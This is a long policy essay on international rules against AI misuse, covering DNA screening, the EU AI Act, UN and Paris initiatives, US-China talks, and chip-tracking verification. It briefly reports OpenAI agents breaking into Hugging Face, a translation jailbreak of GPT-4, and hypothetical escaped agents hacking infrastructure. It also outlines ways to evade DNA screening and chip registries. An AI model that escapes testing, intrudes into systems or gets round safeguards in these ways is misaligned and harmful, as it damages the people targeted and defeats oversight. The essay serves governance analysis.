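Cloud providers would not need to read what customers do on the machines to carry out the customer check. This protects honest customers' privacy but limits what the check can achieve. A gang renting 35 chips looks like a small AI startup, and it could use a stolen identity or a provider in a country with no such rule. The check will also cover fewer people as models that run on a home computer improve.

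### Biology has no quick patch

A head start helps much less against biological weapons. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval. That was extraordinarily fast, but still longer than the highest estimate of the AI gap. The scientists also knew which virus they were fighting. If a model could help people make many different viruses, defenders would not know which vaccine to prepare.

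Governments and AI companies can still make the other steps of an attack harder. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually needs to order DNA from a company. Many of these companies use software that compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms. If it finds a match, an employee asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. The check works equally well whether the customer used Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook.

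Screening of DNA orders has been easy to evade. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. An attacker can also split an order between several suppliers so that none sees enough to be suspicious, or buy a machine that makes short pieces of DNA.

The White House's 2025 Action Plan proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen. It also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers, which would make split orders easier to spot. The funding condition would miss anyone who pays privately, presumably including most terrorists, so legally requiring suppliers to screen would work better. A determined attacker might still find a supplier abroad that doesn't screen, but a less capable one might give up or get caught while looking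 for one.

AI can also design a protein that does the same harm as a known toxin but has a different sequence, which the software may not recognize. With a head start, the suppliers could test their screening against a new model's designs while only trusted partners have the model, and update the software before an open-weight model can produce the same designs.

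## Which international rules exist, and how can a leading country shape them?

A country's rules on DNA orders or AI models protect it less if an attacker can use a supplier abroad. Governments have responded on AI with several codes, some declarations and a law, the European Union's AI Act. Only the Act lets officials fine a company for breaking its rules.

| | Whom it binds | Misuse it covers | What companies report | Who checks | After a breach |
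|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any company offering a powerful model in the EU | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation | Risks and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Fines, or removal from the EU market |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | The same | The same, in more detail | The AI Office | The company must show another way that it obeys the Act |
| G7 Hiroshima framework | Companies that volunteer | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking | Answers to a public questionnaire | Nobody | Nothing |
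| Network of testing institutes | Nobody | Whatever its members agree to test | Nothing | The institutes | Nothing |
| Paris Call | Signatories, by promise only | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking | Known risks and serious incidents | Independent experts | Nothing specified |
| UN panel and dialogue | Nobody | Any non-military misuse | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |

### The European Union's law

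The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". EU law presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10^25 calculations, while California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). A developer training a model on 10,000 H100 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would pass the EU threshold after about 29 days and the state thresholds after about 290.

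Training compute is easy to measure but only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. A small model distilled from a stronger one might be good at hacking and still fall below the threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can therefore also designate models below the threshold that it considers as capable as those above it.

Developers of these models must address the risk of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents and hacking, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Act does not cover AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes, so it does little about misuse by states.

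A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. For example, a company that signs it has two days to report that its model helped cause a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious security breach such as the theft of its weights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), though Meta still has to obey the Act.

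The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now examine a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Later that month the office sent developers its first formal questions. Some were about how developers protect their models, whether outsiders evaluate the models, and how developers monitor use after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the companies. It has not yet announced a fine under these rules, so nobody knows how strict it will be.

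The duty to report incidents has been hard to enforce so far. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post. The duty already existed then, but the AI Office could not yet punish anyone for ignoring it.

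Testers' access to models is another weak point. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, notes that AI companies are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. The code calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. RUSI still prefers the EU's approach over the American order of June 2026, because the EU's powers are set out in public law, while the American threshold is classified.

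The Act also covers powerful open-weight models, though the Commission can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Voluntary promises

The Hiroshima process began in 2023 under Japan's presidency of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies. In the resulting code of conduct, the G7 asks developers to test for dangerous abilities before release and to watch for patterns of misuse afterward. Since 2025, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has run a questionnaire in which companies can describe how they follow the code, and it publishes their answers. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to reply.

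The OECD does not check whether the answers are true, and companies face no penalty for not answering. The answers are still of some use because customers and journalists can compare them with what a company later does.

The network of testing institutes started in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. They develop common ways to test models so that results from different countries can be compared, but the network does not make rules.

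The newest set of promises is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on November 9, 2026. The first signatories were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). By November 23, 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

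ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes what governments and AI developers promised. Developers will disclose their models' abilities and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. The evaluations will emphasize malicious use, particularly hacking and weapons of mass destruction. Non-sensitive results will go into a public collection in a standard format. Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

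The Call has no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with the Call's contents but that such promises have never worked without regulators to follow them up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). He pointed to the Tumbler Ridge shooting, where OpenAI was applying a threshold it had set for itself.

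He is probably right that the Call will not make a reluctant company do anything expensive. The public collection of test results could still be valuable, because if several companies publish comparable results on hacking and one publishes nothing, that company's customers can ask why.

### The United Nations

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular discussion among governments, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). The panel reviews evidence but cannot carry out inspections. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that in June 2026 the panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". The Dialogue first met in Geneva that July, and 111 of the countries there had never taken part in such talks before.

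In September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, asked UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). On the same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

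At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a "multilateral framework for AI risk management, backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework would include common safety measures, coordinated testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*.

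The framework is less ambitious than it sounds. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described it as a structure that countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. The summit's closing declaration included no firm funding, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the work.

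A year is probably enough to agree on common terms and a standard way to report incidents. Independent oversight will take much longer, because most of the companies it would cover are American and the UN cannot enter their offices without American consent.

### Conditions on chips and models

The United States controls most of the best chips and models, so it can make buyers accept certain rules before supplying them. This worked with G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Under American pressure, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

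The conditions were mainly meant to keep the technology away from China. Washington could set similar conditions to prevent misuse, such as requiring a foreign data center to check its customers' identities and report anyone it bans for hacking.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule tried to set conditions for the whole world at once, and it failed. The rule gave 18 close allies and partners nearly unrestricted access to chips and limited most other countries, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal. Unlike G42, which had negotiated for something it wanted, Poland had its limits imposed on it. The Trump administration dropped the rule and complained that it would have downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status.

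Access to models can carry conditions too. After the June restrictions, approved users of Mythos had to accept much stricter terms of use, according to Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*. Such terms are a good way to control a few hundred organizations that badly want a particular model, but they become less effective as open-weight models catch up, because organizations that dislike the terms can use those models instead.

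### The American AI Exports Program

Under the American AI Exports Program, which the White House ordered in July 2025, groups of companies propose complete AI packages for particular countries or regions. Each package must include chips and data centers, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. If the Commerce Department selects a package, the companies get priority access to government loans, loan guarantees, and political risk insurance.

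The administration added details at a summit in India in February 2026. It said it would include partner countries' own leading AI companies in the American packages, arrange new financing, and send volunteers from a "tech corps" to help governments use AI in public services, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*.

The order requires sellers to make sure their packages comply with American export controls and policies on who may use the products, but it does not call for the buying country to adopt any rule against misuse.

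The program has settled little so far, as the case of India shows. India signed an "AI Opportunity Partnership" with the United States that emphasizes "pro-innovation regulation", which spread the American idea of having fewer rules. India was also planning to run models such as DeepSeek on its own computers, according to Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns*, so the partnership has not kept Chinese models out.

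The Commerce Department could strengthen the security part of these packages by favoring ones in which the data center operator screens customers and reports serious attacks to both governments. The companies already do much of this at home, so the extra cost would be small.

### Technical standards and shared tests

Laws often state a goal and leave engineers to work out how to meet it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated pictures, sound and video. OpenAI meets this requirement with two tools that American companies had already built: Content Credentials, a standard developed by a group that includes Adobe and Microsoft, and SynthID, a watermark from Google.

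Something similar could happen with misuse. Other countries will probably copy the best test for biological weapons risk, because designing one takes rare expertise and access to unreleased models, both of which American institutions have. The compute thresholds are a counterexample, since the EU chose its number first and the American states picked a different one.

Shared testing works only if everyone measures the same way. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. Britain and the United States later tested Kimi K3's hacking ability together, which gave both governments the same figures to use in their arguments.

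The US government damaged this cooperation when it briefly asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers. A country that may lose access at any time has more reason to develop its own testing methods, and if it does, the United States has less influence over how other countries test.

### One policy for the whole world

A company that serves users worldwide can apply a rule in other countries without asking their governments. Anthropic enforced its own terms of use when it banned the group in northern Yemen that was building missiles. The controls that six companies promised in the White House accord should also apply abroad, because a hosted model that refuses to design a nerve agent for a user in the United States will usually refuse users in other countries too.

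A law can also affect people in other countries through the companies it regulates. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, so if the EU requires a developer to test a model for biological risks, the company will probably test the version it sells everywhere, which would also benefit users in Kenya. Guterres made a related point in July, saying that if countries align their testing, "safety travels with the technology".

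This effect is weaker when a company can easily stay out of the regulated market. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-interpreting Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A rule spreads best when following it everywhere costs a company less than leaving the market.

The method also depends on the company's goodwill. OpenAI set its own threshold for calling the police and changed it after Tumbler Ridge. A government that relies on a foreign company's policy has no say in how it changes.

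### Does a lead bring influence?

Leading in AI is not enough to write the world's rules. The United States leads, but the only binding rules come from the EU, which has no company at the frontier. The EU's advantage is its market of about 450 million people, many of them rich. At the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that countries should use the same advantage to support the Paris Call, by making its principles a condition of market access.

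The leading country can still weaken rules made elsewhere. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Officials who have to decide whether to fine OpenAI will remember that threat. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI. The Atlantic Council sees European and American approaches growing closer, but it attributes this partly to Europe's wish to revive its own economy, so American pressure is not the only cause.

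Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US Treasury secretary still attended the meeting. The absence of the two governments with the most control over frontier AI greatly reduces what the Call can achieve. But two of the three leading companies joined even though their government did not.

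China is more willing than the United States to sign broad statements. At an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, China was one of 58 countries that called for open and ethical AI, while the United States and Britain declined to sign, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. That declaration committed its signatories to much less than the Paris Call does, so China gave up little by signing.

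Of the six companies that signed the White House accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Paris Call. Both documents call for outside evaluation, so that demand alone can't explain why the other four didn't sign the Paris Call, although it also includes demands for published results and clearer liability. The simplest explanation is that an American company has more to gain by pleasing Washington, or more to lose by refusing it.

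This suggests that the United States has its most reliable influence over its own companies. A federal law requiring frontier developers to test for weapons risks, monitor misuse and report incidents would affect most users of the best hosted models, wherever they live, without other countries having to sign an agreement. The law would not cover Chinese models, and it would affect fewer people if American companies lost their customers abroad.

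It is still unclear whether a lead could also persuade foreign governments to accept rules against misuse, because Washington has barely tried. It has used its lead in chips and models to keep technology from China and to sell more American technology. G42's case shows that buyers will accept demanding conditions to get good chips, but nobody has yet tested whether they would accept a rule against misuse in exchange for them.

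### Access that Washington can withdraw

Allies' first complaint is that they depend on models they could lose overnight. The June shutdown cut off institutions in 15 partner countries less than two weeks after Anthropic had offered them Mythos. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls the shutdown a reminder that much of the world depends on "the whims of the U.S. government".

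At the G7 summit that month, Macron told reporters it was good for Washington to recognize the dangers of frontier models, but he called the ban "strictly nationalist". He warned that American companies could lose value if they switched off access like a light, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

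In India, for example, a very large number of people pay for things through a single national system. If the banks behind it came to rely on an American model to detect fraud, an order from Washington could cut off their access to the model in the middle of a working day.

Froman points out that other countries can choose between American models, which they may lose access to, and open models, which are mostly Chinese and slightly less advanced. Some have already chosen open models. Singapore's national program builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei is marketing DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America, according to RUSI. When a country makes this choice, it becomes harder for the United States to bring it into common rules, and its users move to models that nobody monitors.

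Chinese models may not remain a safe alternative. China's commerce ministry has reportedly met technology companies to discuss limits on exporting their best models. A country could keep running the weights it had already downloaded, but it might not get the next version.

### Rules written without them

The second complaint is about who makes the decisions. Vashistha argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that most of the world has little say in how companies and governments build, test and govern AI. Guterres said that most countries "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures" (quoted in Ajker Patrika). Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of bypassing the UN (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

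A small group of countries has practical advantages. Most countries have no frontier AI company and few people who can test a model for weapons risks, and talks among 190 governments are slow. Ten institutes can agree on a testing method in a few months.

But small groups miss problems in languages their members don't speak. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN panel, said models perform worse and may be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to answer most of a set of harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu. Any attacker with a translation program could have done the same, so testers who speak those languages would have protected Americans as well as South Africans.

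Poorer countries are also less able to deal with an attack. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Requiring companies to warn the authorities within two days does little for a government without staff to handle the warning.

### Monitoring by foreign companies

The third complaint is about the monitoring itself. To detect misuse, an American company has to scan the conversations of foreign doctors, officials and journalists. American law lets authorities with a warrant demand the company's data, even if it is stored abroad. Governments that worry about Chinese spying may reasonably worry about this too.

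Reporting users to the police is harder abroad. OpenAI can call the FBI about an American user and expect a court to eventually review the evidence. If a user in a dictatorship writes angrily about the president, reporting them to the local police might get them tortured. A worldwide duty to report threats would need an exception for such cases, and the company would have to decide which governments it trusted.

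Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants more control for the countries where people use AI models. She said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to switch off a system it has bought. AI companies already block whole countries, so a provider of a hosted model could meet the second demand by agreeing to stop service in Barbados when its government asked. Some citizens might then need protection from a government that tried to silence critics by turning off their chatbots.

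### What the leader could offer

One reply to these objections is that most countries don't need the best models. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the UN panel said in November that countries could avoid many risks by adapting open-weight models or building narrower systems for particular tasks. This is good advice for a ministry that wants a chatbot in its own language, but it doesn't help a bank defend itself against attackers with better models.

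Countries could also build frontier models together. A group including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published a plan for this in 2025. It warned that countries without their own models or computing hardware would have to choose between "dependence and weakness", according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). Europe's planned investment looks far too small to build frontier models. Winter-Levy thinks it makes more sense for a country to control something the leaders in AI need, as the Netherlands does with its chipmaking machines, because this is useful in almost any future.

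The UN's offers are smaller. Its network for teaching AI skills has 27 centers in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Guterres has proposed a fund that would start with about $3 billion and could pay for testing in local languages, but no donor has come forward. OpenAI's $200 million pledge to the Genesis Mission equals about a fifteenth of that amount.

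The most useful offer would be reliable access to defensive tools. Anthropic's offer to 15 countries was a good start, but events in June showed that countries can't rely much on a company's promise if its government can cancel it. Microsoft's statement that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe is somewhat reassuring, but only Washington can promise not to give such an order without warning.

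The United States could promise, for instance, that hospitals, banks and power companies in partner countries will get security models at the same time as their American counterparts. It could also promise to give a reason and 30 days' notice before ending their access, except in an emergency. In return, the partners would screen DNA orders, check who rents large amounts of compute, and report serious AI incidents to each other. These rules would protect the partners as well as the United States, so Washington should not need threats to get them accepted.

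## Could rivals agree to rules, and could anyone check compliance?

China is a harder case than America's partners. It builds its own near-frontier models, publishes many of them, and has reason to suspect that American rules are meant to hold it back.

Still, neither the US nor the Chinese government gains when criminals or terrorists get dangerous capabilities. A gang using an open-weight model could attack Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones, and an engineered virus would spread across borders. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that, after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that both countries were increasingly concerned about misuse.

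This shared interest has limits. Both governments want to keep biological weapons from terrorists, but they also spy on each other's networks, so neither will readily give up a model that is good at hacking. Some rules would also burden one side much more than the other. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a ban on publishing the most dangerous weights would mainly hurt Chinese companies.

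### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. At the end of the visit, both sides announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

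Their statements were almost identical. The White House said the dialogue was "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence), and China's version had "AI" in place of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement did not include that claim, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and China promised one "in November 2026".

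Neither statement mentioned misuse, but China's account of the talks did. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account, Xi said the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Hours before the meeting, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department).

The incident channel could be useful even without rules. If an American company's AI agent escaped during testing and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government. A quick message could explain the accident before China retaliated. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons.

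But the White House gave no date for opening the channel, and the two sides have not made clear which incidents it covers or what they would have to tell each other, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Once the channel is open, either side could still decline to answer, as China's defense minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two countries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* channel (2026).

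Before the November talks, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the promised round took place as a separate meeting, but Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks.

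The next day Trump announced that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. But the new promise did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained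 how it would work.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Sky News Arabia. They have agreed to keep talking but have not yet agreed on any rule that an inspector could check.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Belfield, who designed the allied AI project, also proposes two international institutions that would check compliance. The first is an International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully.

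Belfield's agency would set standards for developing frontier models safely and certify countries whose laws met them. It would also monitor companies and data centers. Only certified countries could import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips. A Gulf state that wanted 100,000 chips, for example, might first have to pass a law requiring safety tests and let the agency check that companies obeyed it. Members would also get help from the agency with skills and computing power.

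The agency could start with simple checks, such as comparing the level of security a company had promised for its next model with what independent testers found. Remote monitoring and visits to data centers would come later. Belfield expects the process to take years or decades. The IAEA opened in 1957 but did not have its standard agreement on inspections until the early 1970s.

He thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. The United States and China distrust each other, China objects to the chip controls, and the allies would fear Chinese spies. That may be realistic, but the agency would then do little to settle the rivalry between the United States and China, which matters most. It could show Washington what was happening in Gulf data centers but not in Chinese ones.

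Belfield suggests that the allied project could also reassure China by sharing some test results and perhaps allowing inspections, as the United States and Russia did under their nuclear arms treaties. China would still have to decide whether to offer the same in return.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

The second institution would track the chips. Belfield calls it a Secure Chips Agreement and would introduce it in four phases:

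1. Every advanced AI chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records its owner from the factory until someone destroys it. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Each holder signs for the chips it receives, so that if some disappear, the last one to sign has to answer for them. Inspectors make random checks.
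3. Manufacturers build security features into new chips.
4. Members refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to countries that do not follow the agency's rules.

Checking a small random sample of chips can reveal a large diversion. Suppose a data center has registered 100,000 chips and secretly sent 1,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who looks for 300 randomly chosen chips has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 chips are gone, the chance falls to about 26%, but 100 chips are far too few to train a frontier model.

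The features on the chips would make the chips harder to hide. To check a chip's location, a computer near its reported location could send it a coded question and time the answer. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the question and answer together take no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed up the signal, so a chip in Shanghai could not pass for one in Frankfurt.

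Other features could limit how many chips work together, or make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a digital permit. Such permits would make stolen chips useless, but whoever issued them could also switch off another country's computers. After the Fable shutdown in June 2026, many governments would hesitate to give Washington that power. Belfield mentions a design in which several parties must approve a large training run, which seems easier for allies to accept.

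Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found chip smuggling to be small. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, so a registry would probably start with a large gap. The gap would matter less each year if members tracked new chips properly, because old chips soon become outdated. But the registry would not include chips that China makes for itself unless China joined.

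Some countries would also resent being divided into those that can buy freely and those that have to earn access. Belfield acknowledges this, but points out that the current controls already divide countries this way. Under his agreement, a country would at least know what it had to do to get better access.

### What an inspector can see

Verification means checking, by technical means or inspection, that a party keeps an agreement. How well it works depends on what the agreement covers.

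| What the rule covers | How to check it | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A registry, random audits, location signals | Smuggled chips and those made outside the agreement |
| Data centers | Satellite pictures, power use, visits | What the chips inside are doing |
| Large training runs | Advance notice, remote checks on whether chips are busy | Runs split between sites, or ones that need less compute |
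| Individual uses | Records kept by the company running the model | Anything done on a private computer |

A training run of 10^26 calculations, the threshold in California and New York, would take about 32,000 H100 chips to finish in 90 days if each chip did 400 trillion useful calculations a second. By Belfield's rough figures, those chips would use about 32 megawatts, as much power as a town. Satellite images could show a building that size, but not whether the chips inside were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

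An inspector could look for undeclared training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with such a run, but it might also be serving ordinary customers, so a missed answer would only be a reason to ask questions. The inspector would learn nothing else about the chip's work, which would protect trade secrets.

A country that wanted to cheat could spread a training run across several smaller sites. In one experiment that Belfield cites, training a small model this way took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. A determined government might accept that delay. Better training methods are a bigger threat to his plans, as he admits, because they could let developers build powerful models with far less compute. Distillation already does this to some extent.

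On-site inspections would reveal more, but companies fear losing their secrets. The American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason. Belfield proposes that inspectors visit only the largest data centers and open a few randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment.

### Why a rule on misuse is harder to check

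Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips running for months, but someone may be able to misuse one with a few chips in an afternoon. Kimi K3 fits on 35 H100s, about one nine-hundredth of the number in the training example. An inspector would probably overlook 100 missing chips, which are enough to run two copies of the model.

Random checks are also a poor way to detect misuse. In the earlier example of a company with 100 million conversations a day, 10 of them dangerous, an inspector would have to read about 26 million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous one. No government would let a foreign inspector read that many of its citizens' conversations. An inspector who did read a dangerous conversation might not recognize it, since a security team and a gang can ask for the same thing.

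Governments may also commit the worst misuse themselves. If hackers with links to a state attack a bank, the government can say it had nothing to do with them. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is also hard to check. An inspector could see that an officer approved a strike, but not whether the officer thought about it or simply accepted the machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions people must make.

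A ban on misuse can fail if no one checks compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program ever, with tens of thousands of workers. Russia did not admit the program until 1992.

A more promising approach is to agree on precautions that outsiders can test. A country could promise that its companies would not publish the weights of any model above a certain level of hacking ability. A breach would be easy to find because the weights would be public, and American and British testers already test Chinese models for hacking ability. Governments could also send disguised orders to each other's DNA suppliers, as the MIT researchers did, or check whether each other's hosted models refuse to help with weapons.

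These tests would show whether a country was making it easy for criminals to get dangerous tools, which both governments say they want to prevent. They would not detect a secret state program.

### What nuclear history suggests

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That June, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants everywhere and inspect the rest, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after this system was in place.

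The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It abstained when a UN commission approved the plan in December, and its opposition in the Security Council kept the plan from being adopted. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Stalin might have rejected any plan, because he had already ordered a crash program to build the bomb. But the Baruch Plan gave him little reason to accept. He would have had to open a secretive country to inspectors and give up his own bomb program, while trusting the Americans to give up their bombs later.

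President Eisenhower made a different offer in December 1953, when the Soviet Union and Britain also had the bomb. His Atoms for Peace proposal offered countries help with nuclear research and power if they used it peacefully. The proposal led to the IAEA, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended the bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognized nuclear powers promised to work toward disarmament.

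Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries also relied on American or Soviet protection.

Trading access for promises also had drawbacks. India used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Until after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid a weapons program from inspectors, who mostly visited sites it had declared. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. A country could likewise join Belfield's chip agreement, buy several hundred thousand chips and then leave, though the chips would become outdated much sooner than a reactor would.

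The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Cold War. Both had large arsenals, and neither wanted more countries to get nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree to keep dangerous AI models from criminals and terrorists without first agreeing on limits for themselves.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear material is much easier to guard than a model. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and inspectors can detect when that much goes missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so there is no missing material to detect. Enriching uranium also requires a physical plant, while anyone, including a terrorist group, can download an open-weight model.

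Few businesses have a legitimate need for weapons-grade uranium, but thousands need a model that can find security flaws in their software. An AI agreement therefore can't simply keep this dangerous ability from almost everyone.

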